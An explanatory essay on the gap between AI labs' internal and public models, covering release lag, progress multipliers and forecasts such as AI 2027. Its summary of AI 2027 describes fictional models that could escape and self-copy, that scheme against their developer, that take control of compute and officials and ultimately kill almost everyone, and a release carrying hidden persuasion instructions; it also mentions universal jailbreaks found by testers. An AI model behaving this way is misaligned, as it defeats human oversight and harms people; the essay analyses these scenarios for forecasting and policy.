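# Will AI labs keep their strongest models to themselves? Forecasts of a widening gap between internal and public AI

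## What is the gap between internal and public AI, and how can it be measured?

The gap between internal and public AI is the difference between what the best model inside an AI company can do and what the best model available to everyone else can do. It exists because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), use new models in-house before selling them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, noted that they often use them for AI research itself. In several forecasts, the gap grows because labs keep their strongest systems to build still stronger ones and sell the public something smaller or older. By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also doubted whether some models were safe to release at all, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees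 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

People discussing the gap tend to conflate how long the public waits for a model with how much better the unreleased models are. Distinguishing the two is useful because the wait can shrink while the difference in ability grows.

### How a model gets from training to the public

A lab first trains a model to predict text, using nearly the whole internet, and then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Employees start using the model before this training ends. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that its staff used snapshots of the model during late-stage training and that more of them did so over time. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) collects such statements and also finds signs of early internal use of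 Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The only duration he gives is for an older model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023.

Some safety testing happens even before internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before opening it widely to its own staff, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the further safeguards that labs usually add for outside users: training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and limits on use. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

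The filters also need testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers early access to classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The testers found universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the labs used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Some delay is also normal because preparing a model for release takes work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists building the user interface, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and press, and training the model further in skills that customers want and AI researchers don't, such as designing slides. A lab that wasn't trying to keep its models to itself would still have to do all of this, so a delay alone is poor evidence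 that a lab is holding back.

The last step is release, which can come in stages. A lab may first give restricted access to chosen organisations or users, then either move to general release or keep access restricted. Pistillo points out that a lab's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or last for the model's whole life.

### What counts as internal deployment

Kwon and Casper, writing about regulation, define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization". Exclusivity matters to regulators because it removes the user complaints, press coverage and tests by outside researchers that provide information about a product on the market. The public learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

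Charnock and colleagues count a model as internal if a lab gives it privileged tasks, and they reject the requirement that it be used exclusively inside the lab. They define privileged tasks as those that materially shape the lab's research, development or operations: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. A model with millions of customers counts if it also writes the lab's training code. Their reason is that most of the dangers of such work do not depend on whether the model has been released. For example, a misaligned public model could still plant a vulnerability in its successor's code. They prefer a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the lab can use, because these raise problems of their own. Outsiders have trouble judging what the strongest models can do, and therefore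 how much harm would follow if someone stole them.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Kwon and Casper refer to systems, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards, while Charnock and colleagues refer to models. Kwon and Casper open with the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells, set up with access to a company's private code. Anybody can buy the product, but nobody outside the company has that set-up. Both papers could treat this as internal deployment. They differ on whether to count a researcher doing the lab's work with the same version that customers get.

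The wider definition of internal deployment is more useful for judging the forecasts, provided unreleased models have a separate term. Internal deployment then means a lab's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use that model. An unreleased model is one that exists inside a lab but that the public cannot use, including a model under restricted access. The forecasts need both terms because any internally deployed model can speed up a lab's research, but only an unreleased one puts the lab ahead of the public. A lab might automate half its research with a model that anyone can buy, without creating a gap between internal and public models.

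### From waiting time to difference in ability

Release lag is the time between a model's first serious use inside a lab and its general public release. Capability gap is how much more the best internal model can do than the best public one. The progress that a lab makes during the lag connects them:

**capability gap = pace of progress, summed over the release lag**

In symbols, let p(s) be the pace of progress at time s, with 1 for the normal pace, and let L be the release lag. The gap at time t is then

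G(t) = ∫ p(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

and if the pace is steady this is simply p × L. The answer comes out in months of progress at the normal pace.

| Release lag | Pace of progress | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | normal | 3 months of normal progress |
| 3 months | 2 times normal | 6 months |
| 3 months | 5 times normal | 15 months |
| 2 months | 5 times normal | 10 months |
| 18 days | 5 times normal | 3 months |

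In the fourth row, the lab has cut the wait before release from three months to two, yet the public is more than three times as far behind in progress as it was at the normal pace. To hold the gap at three months of normal progress, a lab moving at five times the normal pace would have to release its models about eighteen days after first using them. If the pace changes during the wait, the gap is the sum of each month's progress. For example, one month at the normal pace, one at double and one at triple add up to six months of normal progress.

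Patel makes the same argument in words and also expects the lag to lengthen, which would multiply the effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, a three-month lag would equal about six months of progress at the historical rate, with a range of about four to nine months.

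METR (2025) measures the distance between two models in effective compute, a more exact unit than a "month of progress". Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. The distance is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model had twice the compute and its algorithms used it three times as efficiently, the distance is a factor of six. If, for illustration, effective compute grows fourfold in a normal year, a three-month gap is a factor of about 1.4 and a fifteen-month gap is a factor of about 5.7. Effective compute does not measure how much more useful the newer model is.

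The formula also gives the gap only on the day a new model comes out. The gap then grows until the next release, because the public model stays the same while the lab keeps making progress. With a three-month lag, a release every two months and progress at the normal pace, the gap varies between three and five months of progress. Internal progress is uneven too, so a lab that has just released its newest model and has nothing better yet temporarily has no gap in models.

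### When the public gets a different model

The arithmetic so far assumes that the public eventually receives the same model the lab was using, but it may instead receive a distilled version, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. To make it, the lab runs the large model on many prompts and trains the small one to reproduce its answers, or to match the probabilities the large model gave to each possible next word. The small model costs much less to run and keeps a good part of the large one's skill, though seldom all of it.

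Because labs can sell distilled versions of their models, the length of the lag may not reflect the size of the gap. A lab could keep its largest model in-house for good, so that the lag for that model never ends, and still sell a distilled version that is nearly as capable. It could also sell a weak copy soon after building the original, in which case the lag would be short but the gap wide. Charnock and colleagues therefore want labs to say how their internal and public models are related, including whether one is a distilled variant of the other.

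Release dates don't capture the whole gap, because the same model can get more done inside a lab than in public use. The internal version may have access to the company's code, permission to launch training runs and fewer safeguards. The lab can also let it use far more computing power on each problem.

### How much faster does AI make the research?

The forecasts take the formula's pace from the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best known of the forecasts, gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, at which a lab achieves in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI.

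The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it is much smaller than the speed-up on any single task. *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the reasoning behind the scenario's later stages. In it, AI that makes coding about 100 times faster raises the multiplier only to 5, because people still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

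It would be a mistake to put that 5 straight into the formula, because the multiplier covers algorithms only. Progress also comes from adding compute, and clever AI researchers do not make chips arrive sooner. If algorithms account for a share a of normal progress, and everything else carries on at its usual speed, a multiplier of m gives an overall pace of

p = a × m + (1 − a)

*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms. Multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 then makes overall progress 3 times as fast, so a three-month lag amounts to nine months of progress. The table's bottom rows are instead based on a fivefold speedup in all progress. Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would make the gap roughly ten to thirteen months. People who agree on the multiplier can therefore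 still differ by several months in their estimates of the gap.

The multiplier is also relative. It compares a lab's pace with that of a hypothetical lab doing the same research without AI help. Nobody can observe the hypothetical lab, so every figure for the multiplier is an estimate. A high multiplier also may not last. At a multiplier of 100, a year's worth of normal improvements would take less than four days, but *AI 2027* notes that the lab would soon run into the same diminishing returns and physical limits that slower researchers would reach later.

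### Measuring the gap, and testing the forecasts

Release dates are public, but the start of the release lag is harder to date. When staff adopt a model gradually, snapshot by snapshot, "first serious use" has no obvious date, and outsiders have to rely on whatever the system card mentions.

The direct way to measure the capability gap is to give the best internal model and the best public model the same tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report internal models' scores on benchmarks of AI research and software engineering, and describe broadly where those models outperform public ones. They acknowledge that the strongest models may already score near the maximum on these tests, in which case models with quite different abilities would get similar scores. Outsiders can also inspect the models. Charnock and colleagues cite a risk assessment from early 2026, for which METR examined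 the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The forecasts can also be tested. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future, written so that its details can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, describes the method as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, estimating how fast events are following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the forecast to match. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.

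Overall, the group judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each of the fifteen numerical predictions equally, seven of which were about compute, would have given 75%. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside effort from April 2026, sorted 53 predictions by status and found 27 confirmed, ahead or on track, four behind, and 22 still emerging or too early to test. Such grades can become outdated quickly. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI-driven acceleration was running five months ahead of the scenario.

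The speed-up from AI inside a lab matters most for the gap, but it is much harder to grade than revenue or benchmark scores, which are fairly easy to look up. The AI Futures Project marked the speed-up as behind schedule for 2025, mainly because its members had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of that year.

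## What does AI 2027 say labs will sell and what will they keep?

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever American lab is leading. Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain sells its best model after a delay of a few months. From January 2027, it sells weaker models and uses its best model to build the next one.

### Who wrote it, and how literally to take the dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen had founded a group that advises American politicians on AI, and Dean was a Harvard student specialising in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

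In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a similar forecast covering the years up to 2026. He anticipated chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander praises the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) but also lists its misses, such as a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

AI 2027 builds its scenario one period at a time. Its writers started with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments and respond to one another's moves. (The AI Futures Project's credits give a looser count of more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants.) This is a good way to test whether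 a sequence of decisions is coherent, but it is weaker evidence about what a real company would do, because a participant playing OpenBrain's chief executive doesn't risk losing real customers.

The title can mislead readers about the dates. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's median for when AI research by AIs would take off moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still working on the scenario. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures they considered. The authors added a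 note about this to the scenario in November 2025. They were still correcting news reports about their dates in early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Some details also deserve less weight than others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group tried to pick the most likely option on big questions such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in specifics they knew were individually unlikely. The month OpenBrain launches a given product is presumably one of these.

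*AI 2027* expressed much more confidence in its forecast for 2025 and 2026 than in the rest, because up to that point it mostly extended existing trends. It said the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts withholding its best models in January 2027, just after the higher-confidence period ends. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, the real equivalent of that January would fall between March and October 2027, so the part of the forecast that matters most for the gap is not yet due.

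### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

In AI 2027, the public can use a model named Agent-0 in late 2025. OpenBrain has just trained a stronger one, Agent-1, which it uses internally. Agent-1 does many things well, but the company has focused on making it good at AI research, because automating more of that research lets it pull away faster from its Chinese and American competitors. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Several competitors' public models then catch up with Agent-0, including one with open weights, which anybody can download and run. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

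Up to this point, customers have waited a few months and then received the model OpenBrain was using. OpenBrain keeps training Agent-1 after its release, and by January 2027 the latest version can double the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Customers may get some of these improvements too. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it expects releases more often than every eight months and leaves out the smaller ones for brevity.

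In late 2026 of the AI 2027 scenario, competitors seem to be catching up again. OpenBrain responds with Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for customers to adapt. It beats everything else on the market, but the improvements AI 2027 describes over Agent-1 are in price and flexibility.

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, and is about as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments are worth doing. It triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain updates the model every day with new training data, so there is never a finished version with an obvious launch date. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection, though the tests don't show whether it would try to. OpenBrain decides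 not to release it.

In March, algorithmic breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, which codes better and faster than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But the progress multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is just one part of the research. It reaches 10 by June.

OpenBrain intends to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, but in July it releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled version that costs a tenth as much to run. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3 but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. In September the company builds Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 of them raise the multiplier to 50. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that the model is working against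 the company.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best internal model | OpenBrain's best public model | Release lag for the internal model | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 | A few months | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | Ends with the release of Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, latest version | Agent-1, plus the cheaper Agent-1-mini | Not given for the latest version | 2 |
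| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | No release | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | No release of the full model | 4 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 4 months, for the distilled version only | 10 in June, 25 in August |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | No release | 50 |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | No release, but a leak to the press | 50 or more |

### Why OpenBrain holds models back

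OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. AI 2027 casts doubt on this explanation by putting "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, and adds that the company really wants to focus on its own AI research. According to a footnote, further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and a delay of a few months before release is usual.

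The story is hard to use as a test because all of these motives predict the same behaviour at first. In January and February 2027, a lab would have a strong unreleased model whether it feared the model, preferred research to sales or was still improving its product, so an outsider couldn't tell which motive it had.

By summer, OpenBrain's motives are easier to tell apart. In May, four months after Agent-2 arrived, the company still has no near-term plan to release it, which is already long for an ordinary product delay. In July it starts selling Agent-3-mini, although outside evaluators, who get the model only a week before launch, report that it looks extremely dangerous. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain can partly defend the release because the model resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists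 can't get much out of it while it stays on the company's servers. But if OpenBrain had withheld Agent-2 mainly out of caution, it would have had at least as much reason to hesitate over Agent-3-mini. We could check a real lab's motives in the same way, by seeing whether it drops a safety objection once a competitor has a similar product.

AI 2027 dates the beginning of the gap to early 2026, a year before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. Safety researchers had long worried that a lab would use AI to speed up its own research so much that people could no longer follow what was happening or work out how to make it safe. OpenBrain cites the danger of such research abilities as a reason not to inform the public. Because its models are best at AI research, the public's picture of the frontier grows more and more out of date. At this stage the public lacks information more than products, since Agent-1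 goes on sale in the same period.

Because OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 internal, its safety team spends less effort on the usual defences against misuse by customers and concentrates on whether the model has developed goals of its own. That is sensible for a model only employees will use, but it would make a sudden release of the full Agent-3 harder.

According to another footnote, OpenBrain made Agent-3-mini cheap to run so that serving customers would not slow down the company's internal work. In the scenario, OpenBrain therefore doesn't have to choose outright between customers and research, though this assumes that customers will pay for the smaller model.

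### Competitors set the release dates

OpenBrain makes all three of its main releases when competitors are catching up, though AI 2027 doesn't state this as a rule. It sells Agent-1 after others match Agent-0, Agent-1-mini when they seem to be closing in again, and Agent-3-mini after trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Before the endings, it never releases a much better model while it is comfortably ahead.

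If a real leader followed that rule, competition would limit the gap. Customers could buy from other companies, so the leader's unreleased models could be ahead of the best public model only by about as much as the leader was ahead of those companies. AI 2027 assumes that the others are three to nine months behind and that they keep selling their best models. If they withheld their models too, nothing would force the leader to release its own.

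Competitors can also offer the public something similar to a model that the leader never releases. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, but the public gets something close to it from other companies after about six months. For a short time in July, those companies' products are better than anything OpenBrain sells, and a customer comparing them would conclude that OpenBrain had fallen behind. The companies know that OpenBrain is still ahead, and they lobby for immediate regulation to slow it down.

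AI 2027 applies the same reasoning to a real case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 was competitive with o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, so by release dates DeepSeek was a month behind. AI 2027 argues that the gap was larger, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and presumably had a predecessor about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

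The scenario's multipliers give a rough idea of how far the gap opens and closes. With algorithms counting for half of normal progress, a multiplier of 3 means that overall progress runs at twice the normal pace, 4 means two and a half times and 10 means five and a half times. Holding each value until the story gives the next one, OpenBrain makes this much progress between the start of January and the end of June 2027:

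2 × 2 + 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 5.5 = 17 months of normal progress

So after six months without a major release, OpenBrain is about a year and a half of normal progress further on. Agent-3-mini then closes much of that distance, though not all of it, because it is weaker than Agent-3. The same arithmetic for July, August and September, with multipliers of 10, 25 and 50, gives

5.5 + 13 + 25.5 = 44 months of normal progress

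By the end of September, the public is therefore more than three and a half years of normal progress behind, only three months after a release that the story's characters experience as a revolution. These estimates depend on the multipliers, which AI 2027 calls highly uncertain. The September figure may also be too high, since AI 2027 expects OpenBrain to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon. Whatever the exact numbers, if research keeps accelerating, each release keeps the public near the frontier for less time than the one before.

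No competitor gets close enough to force OpenBrain to release Agent-4. The nearest is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company only two months behind in September, but AI 2027 shows it competing for military advantage rather than for OpenBrain's customers. Competition from American companies with products to sell pushes OpenBrain to release models, while fear of DeepCent gives OpenBrain's leaders and the White House a reason for secrecy and for continuing to run Agent-4 when the safety team wants to stop.

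### Who knows, and who doesn't

In AI 2027, only 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 American officials are supposed to know Agent-2's full abilities in January 2027. According to a footnote, 140 of the OpenBrain group work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment, or getting the models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Five of the officials come from the government's AI Safety Institute. Chinese spies also know, and in February China steals Agent-2 itself. OpenBrain's secrecy therefore keeps the model from the public and allied governments even though its main foreign competitor has a copy.

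In AI 2027, OpenBrain agreed to share its models before deployment with the UK's AI safety institute, a government body that tests them. But the company defined deployment as external deployment only, so it can run Agent-2 and Agent-3 around the clock on its own research without sharing them with the institute. This leaves Britain uninformed. If the agreement had also covered internal use, British testers would have seen Agent-2 around January. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

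In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access to some copies of Agent-3, because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. By September Agent-3 is no longer the best model. When the allies learn about Agent-4 from the press in October, they are furious that the Americans had been placating them with obsolete systems.

In AI 2027, most ordinary people, academics and politicians underestimate how fast AI is advancing, partly because few have used the newest models and partly because the subject sounds like science fiction. Some officials see an advantage in the delayed release of Agent-2 and Agent-3. While the models stay inside the company, they can't take anybody's job, which gives the government more time to respond.

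After the October leak, the public knows much more about Agent-4 but still can't use it. The *New York Times* reports that tests of the model show extreme abilities in persuasion and bioweapons, and that it could do most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 internally.

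The leak is one of the less certain steps in the scenario. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would have been no memo to leak and the public might have remained unaware of the model for longer.

### What the public receives in the end

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and OpenBrain begins using it internally in November 2027. In December the company gives senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders restricted access to Agent-5. A wider group in government, business and the media can choose from smaller AIs and software products that Agent-5 has designed. The general public has access to Agent-5 itself by mid-2028.

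The release follows a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. It shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, and a footnote says this is true. But the safety case covers misuse by customers, and the danger in this ending comes from Agent-5's own goals. By the time the public can use the model, it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials nearly always follow its advice. The public catches up with the lab about half a year after humans probably lost their last chance to control the future, according to AI 2027. In 2030 Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone.

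In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain soon shuts down Agent-4. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but is much weaker, with a multiplier of 20 compared to Agent-4's 70. The gap between internal and public models shrinks for a while without any release, because OpenBrain's best internal model is now weaker.

The president then arranges for OpenBrain to absorb its five main American competitors and most of their compute, which removes the commercial pressure that led to the earlier releases. OpenBrain keeps two more models, Safer-2 and Safer-3, internal. According to a footnote about the committee's monitoring rules, consumers don't yet have access to the most powerful models.

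AI 2027 puts the next major public release in May 2028, ten months after Agent-3-mini. The new model is a smaller version of Safer-4, the superintelligent model that OpenBrain built in April. A one-month lag is very short, but the research multiplier had already reached 200 in February. At that rate, one month would be worth about eight years of normal progress if the research hit no limits. Customers still get a superhuman model, but it has instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and according to a footnote, nobody tells customers about those instructions.

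OpenBrain has no competitor left to respond to when it releases this model. The release comes as the president announces superhuman AI and the vice president accepts his party's nomination, in an election year when voters are hostile to AI. AI 2027 doesn't state a motive, but the hidden instructions suggest a political one. By 2029 most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that does its best to answer honestly, except on certain topics. A very small group still controls the AIs. AI 2027 presents this ending as a plausible way for humans to stay in charge, but stresses that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in it.

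## Why do other forecasters expect the gap to widen, and who disagrees?

AI 2027 is one of several accounts in which labs stop selling their best models. Most of the others are arguments about incentives, with few checkable dates. Each motive they describe would lead a lab to behave differently. A lab that wants to keep research tools from its competitors has little reason to withhold a model once those competitors have something as good. A lab worried about theft might withhold the model until its security improved.

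### Keeping research tools from competitors

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that AI researchers are a frontier lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. Once a model can do their work, a lab with hundreds of researchers could have the equivalent of tens of millions. The lab with the best model would then improve fastest and pull further ahead in a winner-takes-all race. Because selling the model would give competitors the same labour, Stix and colleagues expect labs to taper off public releases and keep some models internal for their whole working lives. They add that silence about new models might make the race between labs less intense.

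*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the same case and predicts that some important systems may never reach the public. Its examples include an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release, and a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data for its own engineers. The Google example is weaker, since a tool built around one company's code would be of limited use to anyone else.

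"Winner takes all" can refer to an advantage from selling a model or from keeping it for internal research. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. A company with costs like that can beat its competitors by spreading the training cost over many customers, but only if it sells the model. Withholding the model therefore makes sense only if the lead a lab gains by having it do AI research is worth more than the lost sales.

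This motive also depends on the size of the lead. It should be weak while labs are close together and grow stronger if one gets far ahead, because withholding a model denies a competitor that is a month behind at most a month's advantage, while one that is a year behind would gain much more from the model.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found little public evidence of labs keeping models internal. Besides GPT-4's six months in-house, they mention Voice Engine, which OpenAI finished in late 2022 and which became public in early 2024. They also mention an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show delays, but not attempts to deprive competitors of research tools, and Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine. Their best example is Safe Superintelligence, which says its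 first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, implying that it will keep every earlier model internal. But that company has no customers to lose, so its choice is much easier than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Earning more by using a model than by selling it

A lab might also keep a model because it can make more money by using it than by selling it. Financial trading is the clearest case, because a method of predicting prices loses value as more firms use it. Suppose a model could earn $10 billion a year for one trading firm, but only $6 billion a year in total for two, because they would compete away some of each other's profit. A lab that used the model to trade could earn the full $10 billion a year. If it sold the model to both firms, they would pay at most $6 billion a year between them.

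In drug discovery, too, the first company to find and patent a molecule gets most of the reward. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it develop drugs with AI, fits this strategy, but it would fit a plan to sell better tools to drug companies just as well.

Most paid work isn't like trading, though. A hospital's AI-written discharge letters are just as useful if other hospitals have them too. Even in trading, a lab could sign an exclusive contract with one firm and collect much of the $10 billion without learning the business. It could also keep a version trained for trading and sell the general model to everyone else. The profit motive is therefore a better explanation for labs withholding particular abilities or restricting access than for a wide gap in general capabilities.

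### When releases cost more and earn less

Patel, writing in December 2026, expects the drawbacks of releasing a top model to grow and the benefits to shrink. The safeguards and product work that a release requires take effort away from AI research, and the faster that research is going, the more a lab loses with each week diverted from it. He also thinks a lab would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting a little more use out of its current models.

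A simple model shows what this does to releases. Let C be the cost of each release, p the pace of progress, and v the revenue a lab loses per month for every month of progress by which its public model is out of date. If the lab releases every T months, its average monthly cost is

C/T + v × p × T/2

and the cheapest interval is

T = √(2C / (v × p))

If the pace of progress quadruples and nothing else changes, the lab should release twice as often. Progress between releases still doubles, so the public falls further behind despite the shorter wait. If the loss from each release also quadruples, because the diverted researchers would have achieved four times as much, the wait returns to its original length and progress between releases quadruples. The wait grows beyond that only if the loss rises faster still, or if customers start to matter less. Patel expects both the wait and the gap to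 grow, but a faster pace alone would support only a growing gap.

Patel argues that customers already matter less than outsiders assume. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of the world's use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that the real business of such companies is AI that improves AI, and that they serve customers along the way.

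The figures show a lot of internal deployment, but they don't establish a capability gap, since Anthropic's staff may be using the same model version as everyone else. Much of the training compute also goes into models that the company later sells.

Patel also sees a political reason for labs to hold back their models. He thinks AI is a year or two away from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish, though he notes that the data don't yet show this happening. When it does, each release might put another group of people out of work, and labs may fear a backlash from the public or the government. Improving the models without releasing them would attract less attention.

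Holding back a model to avoid a backlash over job losses only works if competitors hold back too, or are well behind. If another company sells a model that can do the same jobs, those jobs disappear anyway and the cautious lab loses the sales. Secrecy can also provoke a backlash, as in AI 2027, where a leak about Agent-4 leads to subpoenas from Congress. Fear of a backlash is therefore a plausible reason for a leading lab to delay a release, but a poor reason to keep a model secret for years.

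### Secrecy and national security

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on national-security grounds that the labs had to lock down their algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to preserve America's advantage over China. He also expected the US government to start a formal project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. A government that regarded the best models as state secrets would be very unlikely to let them be sold to the public.

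But a lab can offer public access to a model and still keep its weights secret, because customers normally send their requests to the lab's servers. A competitor that collects enough of the model's answers can still distil a model of its own, though there are ways to limit this. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to speed up their own work.

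Withholding a model also does nothing to stop spies from stealing it. AI Frontiers points out that a country wanting to reach the frontier would have to steal a lab's internal model, since models are already months old when they go on sale. A wider gap makes such a theft more valuable. In 2025, the labs' security was not clearly good enough to prevent one. Google said its precautions for Gemini 2.5 matched level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 deters hobbyists and level 5 withstands the world's most capable attackers.

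AI Frontiers argues that the delay would be better used as an "adaptation buffer", during which cybersecurity firms could use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. This approach restricts access at first but still leads to release, so the delay is temporary.

Aschenbrenner's argument also assumed that secrecy would give a lasting advantage, and he expected open-weight models to fade. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading proprietary ones. While that remains true, national security can justify withholding a model for months, but justifying years would require a much bigger American lead.

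### What AI 2040 takes for granted

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

The path recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would remove most of the gap, because all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains how radical this is: roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. In an interview about the plan with Rodriguez and Cox, its proponents say that spreading AI broadly is one of their principles and that a huge gap between the public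 and insiders is bad for the world.

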